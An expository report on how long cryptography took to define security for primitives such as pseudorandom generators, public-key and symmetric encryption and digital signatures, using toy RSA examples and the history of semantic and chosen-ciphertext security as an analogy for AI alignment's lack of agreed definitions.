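# How long cryptography took to define security, and what that suggests for AI alignment

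## What a security definition is and how its arrival is dated

Cryptography is the study of methods for doing a job, such as hiding a message or proving who sent it, while somebody is trying to make them fail. Its basic tools are called primitives, and the best known are encryption and the digital signature. A security definition states mathematically what it means for a primitive to do its job, by specifying what an attacker may do and what counts as the attacker's success. For several primitives, that definition came years after the first working version, and sometimes after the public had begun to rely on the tool. The delay interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, because alignment still lacks agreed definitions of this kind, as cryptography once did.

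In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2004) writes that before 1982 someone would propose a scheme, others would try to break it, and the only reason to trust it was that clever people had so far failed. Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA encryption, told Communications of the ACM that much of the earlier work "didn't have a very precise definition of what security meant". Rogaway dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined the security of encryption. He concedes in a footnote that this simplifies the history, because at nearly the same time Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, were defining what it means for bits to look random.

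### The parts of a definition

A definition starts with syntax, which specifies the type of object under discussion by its inputs, its outputs and the algorithms a scheme must supply. A scheme can satisfy the syntax without being secure. Rogaway insists on separating syntax from security, arguing that nobody can say what an object should achieve before saying what it is.

The standard textbook, Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, gives a template for defining security, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". An adversary is any algorithm that attacks the scheme. Its power covers its computing time and the actions it may take, such as whether it may only listen or may also ask for encryptions of messages it has chosen. The template does not restrict the adversary's strategy. Oded Goldreich explains in *On Post-Modern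 Cryptography* (2006) that the attacker moves after the designer has finished and will usually do something the designer had not pictured, so the designer can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing ability.

It is hard to specify what counts as a break. Katz and Lindell have often asked students when an encryption scheme should count as secure, and the first answer tends to be that no adversary can find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted passes that test. The next answer, that no adversary can recover the message, allows a scheme that leaks 90% of it. Students then propose that no adversary can learn any single character, but a scheme could meet that condition and still leak whether the salary in an employment contract is above $100,000. The answer that avoids these problems is that no adversary can compute any function of the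 message from its encrypted form, though even that needs a good deal of work to become a mathematical definition. Goldreich reports that researchers also relied on inadequate definitions of this sort, building schemes that they proved met the definitions and that others later broke.

The last part is a number, the advantage, which measures how much better a given adversary does than it could by guessing.

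### A worked example: the pseudorandom generator

Many programs need more random bits than they can easily collect. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is meant to pass for random. Rogaway (2012) points out in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* that Blum, Micali and Yao's definition of success treats pseudorandomness as a property of a probability distribution rather than of a particular string. This distribution covers all the outputs that random seeds produce.

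In Rogaway's definition, the syntax of a pseudorandom generator requires only a function G from {0,1}^n to {0,1}^N, where {0,1}^n is the set of all strings of n bits and N is larger than n. By this syntax, a function that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros is a pseudorandom generator, although a useless one.

Quality is measured with an algorithm D, called the distinguisher, which can request strings of N bits, one at a time. D runs in one of two games and is not told which.

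- Game 1: at each press, draw a random seed s of n bits and hand D the string G(s).
- Game 0: at each press, draw a random string Y of N bits and hand D the string Y.

D may press as often as it likes within its running time. It then outputs a single bit, 1 if it takes itself to be in Game 1 and 0 otherwise. Its advantage against G is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 0].

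Because of the subtraction, a distinguisher gains no advantage by guessing. One that always outputs 1 is right whenever the game is Game 1, but its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and one that tosses a coin has an advantage of ½ − ½ = 0. An advantage of 0.9 means that D tells the games apart very well, and one of 2^−40 means that it hardly does. If the advantage is negative, swapping D's answers makes it positive.

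Against the generator that always produces 200 zeros, D can press the button once and output 1 if the string is all zeros and 0 otherwise. In Game 1 the string is always all zeros, so D outputs 1 with probability 1. In Game 0 only one of the 2^200 equally likely strings is all zeros, so D outputs 1 with probability 2^−200. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−200, which is less than 10^−60 below the maximum of 1. In his later essay, Rogaway mentions a generator that writes the seed down twice. A distinguisher that checks whether the two halves match has advantage 1 − 2^−100 against it, since a random 200-bit string has matching halves with probability 2^−100.

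However, no generator can resist every distinguisher. Seeds of 100 bits yield at most 2^100 different outputs, a tiny share of the 2^200 possible strings. A distinguisher that tries every seed and checks whether any produces its string has an advantage of at least 1 − 2^−100, whatever G is. Good generators are still secure in practice because that search takes too long. A machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about 40,000 years. A usable definition therefore has to account for running time and for how small an advantage is small enough.

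### Negligible advantage, reductions and simulation

The traditional answer is to let the seed length n grow. An adversary counts as reasonable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of n. An advantage ε(n) is negligible if it eventually falls below the inverse of every such power. Formally, for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n^−c for all n ≥ K. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. A generator is secure if every polynomial-time distinguisher has only negligible advantage.

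Rogaway and his frequent co-author Mihir Bellare popularised an alternative, concrete security, which draws no such line. It reports the advantage as a function of the adversary's resources and leaves the user to decide what is tolerable. The choice of convention had large effects on what cryptographers studied, and Rogaway thinks it widened the rift between theorists and practitioners. But he also holds that both conventions share the same central idea of two games and a distinguisher between them. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* makes a similar point about polynomial time, noting that the security definitions still make sense if "easy" means linear time and "hard" means quadratic time. For dating purposes, a move from one convention to the other therefore does not count as the arrival of a new definition.

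A proof that a scheme meets its definition is usually a reduction, a recipe that turns any successful adversary against the scheme into a successful adversary against something simpler. Anyone who trusts the simpler thing then has reason to trust the scheme. For example, the CBC-MAC is a widely standardised way of attaching a short tag to a message so that a recipient who shares a key can check where it came from. It had no security proof until the 1990s, when Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway showed how to convert a forger of tags, on messages of equal length, into a distinguisher against the underlying cipher. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, calculates that when the cipher is AES, an attacker who has seen tags on a billion one-kilobyte messages forges a new one with a probability at most 2^−55 above the insecurity of AES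 itself. The proof does not establish whether AES is secure.

Simulation is a way to state that an adversary has learned nothing. A simulator is an algorithm that produces, without the secret, what the adversary would have seen, or something no efficient algorithm can distinguish from it. If such a simulator exists, the adversary could have run it instead, and so gained nothing from the real exchange. Rogaway's 2004 essay finds that simulation captures a strong intuition in some definitions but plays a merely technical part in others, including secure key distribution.

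### Five dates for each primitive

The arrival of a security definition can have several dates, because each primitive's history includes five events. Each event is hard to date in its own way.

| Event | What counts | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | Someone publishes, in ordinary words, the job the tool should do | Nobody may have noticed that there was a separate job |
| First scheme | Someone publishes a construction meant to do the job | The idea may circulate in talks long before it reaches print |
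| First deployment | People outside research begin to use the primitive | Early use may be secret, or small enough to escape notice |
| First rigorous definition | Someone publishes a mathematical definition of the primitive's security | Conference and journal versions can differ |
| Accepted definition | Later papers, textbooks and standards use the definition without arguing for it | No single document records it |

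The definitional gap is the number of years from a starting event, either the first scheme or the first deployment, to a closing event, either the first rigorous definition or the accepted definition. One primitive can therefore have four different gaps. Suppose a scheme appears in year 0, a rigorous definition in year 8, the first deployment in year 14, and general acceptance in year 20. Counted from the scheme, the gap is 8 years to the first definition and 20 to the accepted one. Counted from deployment, it is 6 years to the accepted definition and −6 years to the first, because the first definition came before deployment. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, are a real example of a definition preceding use. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed the idea in 1985, and as late as 2012 Rogaway wrote that in its traditional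 form it had made little difference to cryptographic practice.

The four gaps also measure different things. A gap that starts at the first scheme measures how long researchers worked without a precise target, while one that starts at deployment measures how long the public was exposed to a tool whose security nobody had defined. The second is closer to what worries people about AI. Any single figure for "how long cryptography took" therefore depends on the choice of gap.

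The gap is not measured from the date the problem was stated, but that date explains some long gaps. One example is garbled circuits, a technique by which one party evaluates a scrambled version of a computation without learning the other party's input. Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, recounts that Yao described them in talks in the early or mid 1980s, that it became customary to cite a 1986 paper of his that does not mention them, and that over a thousand papers went on to use them. In 2012, Rogaway and his colleagues published a definition of what garbled circuits achieve. He attributes the delay to researchers seeing garbling as a technique for solving other problems, not as a tool with its own purpose. He explains the late definition of authenticated encryption in much the same way. A sceptic could reply that garbled circuits had no gap before somebody decided to treat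 them as a primitive. This objection has some merit, because a gap can only be measured for a tool with a stated purpose.

This report dates the first rigorous definition by its earliest public version and notes where a later version changed the substance. It needs this rule because sources can disagree about the date of even a well-documented event. Rogaway dates Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption to 1982, the year of the conference paper. *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013), a post on the computer-science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, dates the same paper to 1981 and the journal version to 1984, and adds that the definition needed some work in between. It also notes that Communications of the ACM puts the achievement in 1983. A three-year spread matters much more when the gap being measured is five years than when it is several decades.

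### How to recognise acceptance

Three kinds of evidence help show whether a definition has become the accepted one. The most direct is how later papers use it. At first, authors who use a new definition explain why it is reasonable, but after a while they simply state it. This happened with the definition of security for ciphers that work on fixed-size blocks of data, such as AES. Theorists now usually call such a cipher secure if no reasonable adversary can tell it from a random rearrangement of the possible blocks. Rogaway observed in 2012 that even cryptanalysts, who had long regarded recovery of the key as the only convincing attack, had come to accept this definition.

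Textbooks are easier to date, but they lag behind research. Researchers have been using a definition of encryption for years by the time Katz and Lindell call it the "right" one (their quotation marks), so a textbook gives only a latest possible date. The revised third edition of Katz and Lindell (2025) has a chapter title that includes authenticated encryption, which shows that the subject is established but not when it became so.

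Standards require more caution as evidence that a definition has been accepted, because a scheme can become standard without a definition, as the CBC-MAC did. A standard is evidence of acceptance when the definition influences which schemes the standard permits. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quickly standardised two schemes, CCM and GCM, that follow the modern formulation of authenticated encryption. Rogaway reported in 2016 that version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, would allow only schemes of that type.

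Use can also be a misleading sign that a definition has been accepted. In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks proposed a security definition for encryption that processes a message as it arrives, without storing all of it, and that is supposed to stay safe if the user repeats a value meant to be used only once. Two years later a dozen entries in an international competition for encryption schemes claimed to satisfy it. In 2015 Rogaway and three colleagues argued that the definition was wrong. An attacker who could choose the beginning of a message, and have the system append a secret ending and encrypt the result, could recover the entire secret with a small number of requests. Rogaway allows that this weakness may be unavoidable for any scheme of this kind, and he puts more weight on other faults, such as that the definition requires encryption on the fly but in effect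 rules out decryption on the fly. He is not neutral, since he had a replacement to offer. Still, a count of papers alone would have dated the 2012 definition's acceptance to within two years, so a definition should also have to outlast its first serious criticism before it counts as accepted.

### Constructed or discovered

Cryptographers disagree about whether acceptance is part of what makes a definition good or only a sign that people have recognised a good one. In essays from 2004 and 2012, Rogaway argues that people make definitions to serve a community, that these could have turned out differently, and that the best way to judge one is to look back at how much interesting work it led to. His model of a good definition is NP-completeness, the notion of a hardest problem in a certain large class. A 1995 literature survey found more than 6,000 papers a year that contained the term.

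Rogaway's most persuasive case is the hash function, which compresses a string of any length into a fingerprint of, for example, 160 bits. Users want it to be infeasible to find a collision, which is two strings with the same fingerprint. Since there are more strings than fingerprints, collisions must exist, and so must a two-line program that prints one, even though nobody knows how to write it. Under the obvious definition of security, that program has advantage 1, so every hash function is insecure. Ivan Damgård concluded in 1987 that theorists had to consider whole families of hash functions, with a public key to select one. As a graduate student, Rogaway thought this was beyond dispute. Nearly two decades later, he pointed out that functions without a key, which are what people actually use, can be treated rigorously if each theorem gives an explicit method for turning an attack on the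 larger system into a collision. Theorists had thought keys were necessary because of habits in the field that nobody had noticed.

The opposing view is that the definition already existed and had to be found. Rogaway calls this view "realist" and names Goldreich as its clearest representative. Goldreich does not say that definitions are discovered, but he does write that in the first stage of research the functionality behind "a natural security concern is identified", which supposes that there is something to identify. *2012 Turing to Goldwasser and Micali* (2013), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, similarly credits the theory of computing with identifying "the right level of abstraction". Rogaway uses nearly the same phrase, but says that the people who work in a field draw its abstraction boundaries.

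Convergence is a good argument for the realist. Goldwasser and Micali proved their definition equivalent to others that looked very different, and it is natural to think that such definitions describe something that existed before anyone defined it. Katz and Lindell list such proofs among the reasons for believing in a definition, as Alan Turing did for his definition of computation. A realist can also answer the hash-function case by saying that the idea that nobody can feasibly find a collision never changed, only its formal details. Rogaway partly agrees, since he thinks good definitions have a core that survives such variations. How much of a definition belongs to that core is still disputed.

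The two views date a definition's arrival differently. If definitions are discovered, the correct one arrives in the year it is first published, and any time before others adopt it is only a delay in recognition. If they are constructed, there is no correct one to wait for, and a definition arrives as the community accepts it, which has no sharp date. Goldwasser's description fits the second view. When she won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, she told MIT News that her community had "embraced these ideas in the last 30 years". Rogaway goes further and doubts that the process of defining ever ends.

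The philosophical question can stay open, because a realist who wants to know which definition was correct has to consult the same record of later use. Katz and Lindell, after discussing intuition, equivalence proofs and examples, say that perhaps the most important support for a definition is the test of time. We therefore give a single year for the first rigorous definition and a range for the accepted one. The range starts when people other than the definition's inventors use it without defending it, and ends with the first textbook or standard that takes it for granted. Theorists and practitioners may also need separate ranges. Rogaway recalls that the definition of secure key exchange he and Bellare published in 1993 took years to catch on with either group, because theorists found the problem alien and practitioners found definitions and proofs alien.

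## Encryption

People hid messages for more than two thousand years before anyone gave the modern definition of secure encryption, so the gap for encryption depends heavily on the starting event. The first cipher that Rivest (2026) describes in *On the growth of cryptography* is the scytale, a rod around which the ancient Greeks wound a strip of writing. The rod's circumference was the secret key. A gap of two millennia is not very informative, though, because the modern definition relies on distinguishing feasible from infeasible computation, and Rivest dates the theory that does this, computational complexity, to 1965.

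Claude Shannon gave an earlier definition in a classified 1945 memo, published in 1949. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext, the encrypted message, doesn't change the probability of any possible message. This requires a key as long as everything it will ever encrypt, so the short-key ciphers that nearly everyone uses cannot meet Shannon's definition and need a different one.

The more useful starting dates are in the 1970s. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which Rivest dates to 1976. DES is symmetric, meaning that the sender and recipient share a secret key, which in DES is 56 bits long. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a key that the recipient has made public, but only the recipient can decrypt. They did not know how to build such a scheme. Rivest, Adi Shamir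 and Leonard Adleman built one, RSA, and described it in a technical memo in April 1977. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had come up with the same ideas earlier in the decade but kept them secret. Not counting secret work, the 1982 definition came five years after the first public-key scheme.

### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali were students at Berkeley when they wrote that definition, and they started from two complaints about RSA. A function that is hard to undo for random numbers might be easy to undo for English sentences, and even if an attacker can't recover the whole message, parts of it might leak. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), they compare such encryption to covering your face with a handkerchief. Your mother will still recognise you, and strangers can still see your height and hair colour. Partial leaks mattered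 to them because they wanted people to be able to play poker over the telephone, where revealing even the colour of a card would ruin the game. An earlier protocol by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had a leak of this kind.

Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition concerns yes-or-no properties of the message. If a property holds with probability p, where p is at least ½, anyone can answer "yes" without looking at the ciphertext and be right with probability p. A scheme is ε-secure if, for every property that is easy to compute, no adversary who sees the ciphertext can be right with probability greater than p + ε.

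Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, the journal version, extended this to any function of the message, including functions that no computer can evaluate, and called the result semantic security. Let m be a message drawn from a known distribution, let f be any function of it, and let p_f be the probability of the likeliest value of f(m). A scheme is semantically secure if, for every message distribution that can be sampled efficiently, every f and every polynomial-time adversary A,

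Pr[A outputs f(m), given the public key and an encryption of m] ≤ p_f + ε(n),

where ε is negligible in the key length n. The adversary may choose f after seeing the public key, and the bound may fail for a negligible share of keys. Suppose a client tells her broker to buy 60% of the time, to sell 30% and to hold 10%. Anyone can guess "buy" and be right 60% of the time. Under a semantically secure scheme, an efficient eavesdropper who has the ciphertext can do only negligibly better.

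This definition is awkward to use in proofs, because it covers every distribution and every function. Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper also contains a simpler one, now called indistinguishability, which can be put as a game between the adversary and a referee:

1. The referee generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
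3. The referee secretly tosses a fair coin to pick b = 0 or 1, and gives the adversary an encryption of m_b.
4. The adversary outputs 0 or 1 as its guess.

The advantage is

Adv(A) = Pr[A outputs 1 when b = 1] − Pr[A outputs 1 when b = 0],

and a scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage. The messages must have equal length because encryption usually does not hide how long a message is.

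Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme secure in this game is semantically secure. Roughly, if an adversary could use ciphertexts to compute f(m) noticeably more often than by blind guessing, its answers would have to vary with the encrypted message. One could then sample messages, watch the answers, find two messages that the adversary treats differently, and use that pair to win the game.

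### A toy RSA key

Plain RSA loses this game completely, which we can check by hand with a small key. In this example, n = 33 = 3 × 11, the public exponent is e = 3, and the secret exponent is d = 7. The sender encrypts a message m by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33.

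The adversary submits m₀ = 2 and m₁ = 5. Since the key is public, it can encrypt both messages: 2³ = 8, and 5³ = 125, which leaves remainder 26. It answers 0 if the referee returns 8 and 1 if the referee returns 26. It is always right, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. The attack does not require factoring n, so it works just as well against a key of several hundred digits. It also works against any other public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext.

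Goldwasser and Micali's remedy was to encrypt one bit at a time, using fresh randomness for each bit. In the example, the recipient publishes y = 2 along with the same n = 33. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with 33 and sends the remainder when x² is divided by 33. To encrypt a 1, the sender does the same with 2x². A 0 then becomes one of 1, 4, 16, 25 and 31, and a 1 becomes one of 2, 8, 17, 29 and 32. The recipient, who knows the factor 3, divides the ciphertext by it and reads remainder 1 as a 0 and remainder 2 as a 1. With large primes, an eavesdropper who encrypts a candidate bit will almost never get the same ciphertext, and number theorists have long believed that it is hard to tell the two lists apart without the factors. The drawback is that every bit of the message becomes a number about as long as n.

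### Equivalence and its limits

In 1986 Micali, Rackoff and Robert Sloan proved that three definitions of secure public-key encryption are equivalent: semantic security, indistinguishability, and a definition by Yao that uses ideas from information theory. They took this as evidence that cryptographers had found the right definition.

In *A Basic Theory of Public and Private Cryptosystems*, which he presented at a conference in 1988, Rackoff (1990) wrote that existing definitions of security, when anyone stated them rigorously, were "usually overly liberal". His criticism covered the definitions he had discussed with Micali and Sloan. One could change a secure system so that it still met most of the earlier definitions, but an attacker who could influence what the sender wrote could break it immediately. For example, the sender could first transmit a random string, then reveal the secret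 key if the message begins with that string. A message fixed in advance will almost never match, but an attacker who sees the string and can get the sender to begin a message with it learns the key.

The equivalence proof could not have revealed this, because definitions that look different can be equivalent and still leave out the same attack. In Rackoff's replacement definition, the listener chooses the message bit by bit while watching the communication, except for one random bit that it must guess. This listener still only listens and never gets anything decrypted. Rackoff also warned that he had seen no rigorous definition for a group of people who distrust each other and communicate in pairs.

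### Attackers who can obtain decryptions

An attacker on a network can send messages as well as read them, so it can make up a ciphertext, send it to the recipient and see how the recipient responds. Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined security against such attackers in 1990, and Rackoff and Daniel Simon strengthened the definition in 1991. The same year, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor arrived at an equivalent definition, which requires that nobody can turn one ciphertext into another that encrypts a related message.

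Chosen-ciphertext security uses the indistinguishability game but also lets the adversary ask the referee to decrypt ciphertexts of its choice. In Naor and Yung's version, the adversary may do this only before it receives the challenge, which is the encryption of m_b. Rackoff and Simon's adaptive version, now in general use, also allows requests afterwards for any ciphertext except the challenge itself. The blog post *Wonk post chosen ciphertext security in public key encryption part 2* (2018) stresses that the referee will decrypt even a ciphertext that differs only slightly from the challenge.

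Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme fails this test. In the toy version, multiplying any ciphertext by 2 flips the bit inside it, so 4, which encrypts a 0, becomes 8, which encrypts a 1. An adversary can double the challenge ciphertext, ask for the decryption and flip the answer, which gives it an advantage of 1. Plain RSA also fails. To decrypt 26, the encryption of 5, the adversary multiplies it by 4³ and takes the remainder, which is 14. It then asks for the decryption of 14, which is 20, and divides by 4 to get 5.

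*Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) explains why protocols need the stronger definition. Engineers tend to think of encryption as a sealed envelope and to design protocols accordingly, but a scheme can hide every bit of a message and still let an outsider alter it. If auction bids are encrypted under plain RSA, a rival could transform Alice's encrypted bid into one 10% lower without learning the amount. Shoup argues that chosen-ciphertext security is the best available approximation to the envelope, and that a protocol designed for envelopes can usually rely on any scheme that has it.

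### Why practice waited

Shoup gives two reasons why people who built systems did not take the definition seriously. They thought the attacks were too hard to carry out, since no sensibly designed server would decrypt messages on request, and they thought protection was too inefficient. At first they were right about the inefficiency. Dolev, Dwork and Naor's 1991 scheme came with a proof, but Shoup estimated that encrypting one short message with it would produce gigabytes of ciphertext and take trillions of operations on long numbers. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway proposed an efficient alternative called OAEP, which scrambles a message with random bits before applying RSA. They argued that it was secure by treating a hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

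Meanwhile SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, used an older padding format called PKCS #1. A correctly padded block starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and the message. The random bytes stop an attacker from encrypting both candidates and comparing the results with the ciphertext. But Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that the format is insecure if an attacker can tell whether a server accepts the padding, which servers often revealed through an error message.

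The attacker starts with a recorded ciphertext c, whose padded message m is unknown. It picks a number s and sends the server c·s^e mod n, which decrypts to m·s mod n. Most of the time the server reports an error. When the server doesn't, the attacker knows that m·s mod n begins with 00 and 02, and so lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes. This confines m to a set of intervals. After a few successes a single interval usually remains, and the attacker then chooses s so that each further success roughly halves it, until only m is left. Bleichenbacher estimated that a 1024-bit key would take about 2^20 (roughly a million) messages, and Shoup cites experiments that needed between 300,000 and two million.

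In this attack, the server reveals only one bit per message, far less than the full decryptions the adversary receives in the 1991 game. Bleichenbacher noted that people often regarded chosen-ciphertext weaknesses as only theoretical, because they pictured an attacker who got back full decryptions. The 1991 definition had seemed stronger than necessary, but it covered a practical attack that its critics had not imagined.

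The argument that provably secure schemes took too much computation weakened in the same year. Ronald Cramer and Shoup published a scheme whose proof of chosen-ciphertext security did not assume a perfectly random hash function, and it took about twice as much computation as ElGamal, a well-known 1980s public-key scheme. So Shoup was promoting his own work when he wrote that there was "very little excuse" for not using provably secure schemes. He also reported that RSA's padding standard was moving quickly to OAEP and could have done so much earlier. SSL's successor, TLS, nevertheless kept the old padding as an option, with countermeasures against the attack, until version 1.3 removed it in 2018.

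### Symmetric encryption

Symmetric encryption got its standard definition later than public-key encryption did, although DES was already in wide use. In 1997 Bellare, Anand Desai, Eron Jokipii and Rogaway adapted the indistinguishability game to shared keys. The adversary has no public key to encrypt messages with, so they let it submit many pairs of messages. It receives either the encryption of the left message every time or the encryption of the right message every time, and must work out which. They also compared this definition with several others and calculated how much security is lost in moving from one to another.

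It is debatable whether the first definition dates from 1997. Rackoff's paper covers shared keys as well as public ones, and his listener can already choose messages. If a definition is dated by its earliest public version, his 1988 talk has the stronger claim, and the 1997 paper gave the definition the form that later work used. Neither deals with an attacker who tampers with ciphertexts, a problem that led cryptographers to combine encryption with message authentication.

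### A definition reopened in 2021

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Some schemes run much faster by giving only approximate answers, which are acceptable for statistics or machine learning. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio pointed out that the standard game doesn't account for what these answers reveal once decrypted. The small error in each answer depends on the secret key, so an eavesdropper who sees a few answers may be able to work out the key. They carried out this attack against a leading approximate scheme that satisfied the standard definition.

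In the stronger game they proposed, the adversary also sees the decrypted results of some calculations, but only those whose correct answer would be the same whichever message the referee had encrypted. For schemes that always decrypt exactly, this game is equivalent to ordinary indistinguishability. But in 2024, Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues, and separately Marina Checri and colleagues, used rare decryption errors to attack supposedly exact schemes in this game. By then, other researchers were proposing to adjust the definition to the particular calculations an application performs. A new kind of scheme had led researchers to reconsider which definition to use, nearly four decades after the equivalence proof.

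### Closing dates

The main candidates for when security was defined for public-key encryption are 1982, when Goldwasser and Micali published their definition; 1991, when the adaptive chosen-ciphertext definition appeared; and the years in which that definition became accepted. Gaps that end in 1982 are two years longer if measured to the fuller 1984 version of semantic security, which Shoup prefers.

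Acceptance is harder to date, but a range of 1998 to 2004 fits the evidence. In 1998 Shoup described chosen-ciphertext security as "generally agreed" to be the right definition, but he was still writing an article to persuade engineers that it mattered. His 2004 talk, *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, reported that standards bodies were demanding it. *A Brief History of Security Models for Confidentiality* (Dent, 2009) reported that the definition was so familiar that people often applied it to new primitives without thought.

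| Starting event | Closing event | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greek scytale | Semantic security, 1982 | More than 2,000 |
| Shannon's perfect secrecy, 1949 | Semantic security, 1982 | 33 |
| DES, 1976 | Symmetric definition, 1988 or 1997 | 12 or 21 |
| RSA memo, 1977 | Semantic security, 1982 | 5 |
| RSA memo, 1977 | Adaptive chosen-ciphertext security, 1991 | 14 |
| RSA memo, 1977 | Its acceptance, 1998–2004 | 21–27 |
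| Early commercial use of RSA, 1987 | Semantic security, 1982 | −5 |
| Early commercial use of RSA, 1987 | Acceptance of chosen-ciphertext security, 1998–2004 | 11–17 |

The 1987 date comes from Rivest, who lists the software firm Lotus first among the customers of the company that sold RSA. Semantic security was defined before then, so measuring from 1987 gives a negative gap, which makes the history look better than it was. The definition covered only eavesdroppers, and an attacker who could also send messages could break the padding that SSL later used. It is fair to say that researchers took five years to write a rigorous definition of public-key encryption, but the public relied on such encryption for closer to 11 to 17 years without an accepted definition that matched its use.

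## Digital signatures

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* traces the idea to 1970, when Diffie was working at Stanford for the AI researcher John McCarthy. McCarthy was interested in buying and selling through home terminals, which led Diffie to ask what could replace the signature on a paper contract. A key shared by the buyer and seller would not work, because either of them could write a message with it and claim the other wrote it. Diffie thought of using public keys in May 1975, and he and Hellman published the proposal in November 1976. The signer would apply the secret operation of a public-key scheme to the message, and anyone could then apply the public operation to the signature and check that the result matches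 the message.

The first scheme that worked this way was RSA, in April 1977. Its inventors wrote in the abstract of their 1978 journal paper, which Rivest reproduces in his lecture, that "Signatures cannot be forged". Michael Rabin published a scheme based on square roots in January 1979. In October of that year, Leslie Lamport published one that needs only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

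### Two scales

Cryptographers still use the definition that Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest introduced in a 1984 conference paper, *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem*. They expanded the paper into a journal article, *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988). They complained that people had been calling signature schemes secure without specifying the attack, so it was no surprise when an unforeseen attack broke one. To fix this, they separated what the attacker can obtain beforehand from what the attacker achieves.

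They listed five kinds of attack, from weakest to strongest:

1. In a key-only attack, the attacker has nothing but the signer's public key.
2. In a known-message attack, the attacker also sees signatures on some messages, but does not choose them.
3. In a generic chosen-message attack, the attacker picks a list of messages for the signer to sign, but must fix the list without regard to the signer's public key.
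4. In a directed chosen-message attack, the attacker may look at the public key before fixing the list.
5. In an adaptive chosen-message attack, the attacker may choose each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.

The fifth is plausible, because a notary public signs more or less whatever people bring in. Other users would also like to sign documents that someone else has prepared without putting their key at risk.

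The second scale has four kinds of success, from most to least damaging:

1. A total break gives the attacker the secret key.
2. Universal forgery gives the attacker some other efficient way to sign any message.
3. Selective forgery produces a signature on one particular message that the attacker chose in advance.
4. Existential forgery produces a signature on at least one message that the signer did not sign. The attacker may have no control over the message, which could be gibberish.

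A scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir shows why a security claim must specify both the kind of attack and the kind of success it rules out. Cryptographers had proved that recovering the scheme's secret key was as hard as factoring, even for an attacker who could request signatures on chosen messages and use earlier signatures to choose later ones. John Pollard then found a way to forge a signature on any message from the public key alone, without learning the secret key. The proof was correct, but it ruled out only key recovery, the most damaging kind of success.

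### Forging with the toy key

Both ends of the second scale are easier to see with numbers. The toy RSA key from the encryption section has n = 33, public exponent 3 and secret exponent 7. The signer raises a message to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and comparing the remainder with the message.

An attacker who has only the public key can choose a signature first and then compute the message it signs. With an RSA modulus of 33 and a public exponent of 3, cubing 5 leaves remainder 26, so 5 is a valid signature on 26. This is an existential forgery, and it works against every scheme of the kind Diffie and Hellman suggested.

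If the signer will sign other messages on request, the attacker can also choose which message to forge a signature on. Suppose the attacker wants a signature on 8 and asks the signer to sign 2 and 4. The signatures are 29 and 16, the remainders when 2⁷ = 128 and 4⁷ = 16,384 are divided by 33. Their product is 464, which leaves remainder 2. The cube of 2 is 8, so 2 is a valid signature on 8, which the signer never signed. The forgery works because RSA is multiplicative, meaning that the signature of a product is the product of the signatures.

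The attack also works on a number that is not a product of smaller numbers. To forge a signature on 5, the attacker can add the modulus, 33, to get 38, which is 2 × 19, and ask for signatures on 2 and 19. The signatures are 29 and 13, and their product leaves remainder 14 when divided by 33. This is a valid signature on 5 because the cube of 14 is 2,744, which leaves remainder 5.

Designers usually dealt with both forgeries by requiring every message to contain a long checksum, so that a number the attacker stumbled on would almost never count as a message. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. It stops these forgeries but does not prove that there are no others.

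### The definition as a game

Goldwasser and colleagues combined the strongest attack with the least damaging success. A scheme that withstands this combination withstands every other pairing on the two scales. Cryptographers call the property existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack, and it fits the same format of adversary and referee as the encryption games:

1. The referee generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the adversary the public key.
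2. The adversary submits messages one at a time and receives a signature on each before choosing the next.
3. The adversary outputs a message m and a signature s.

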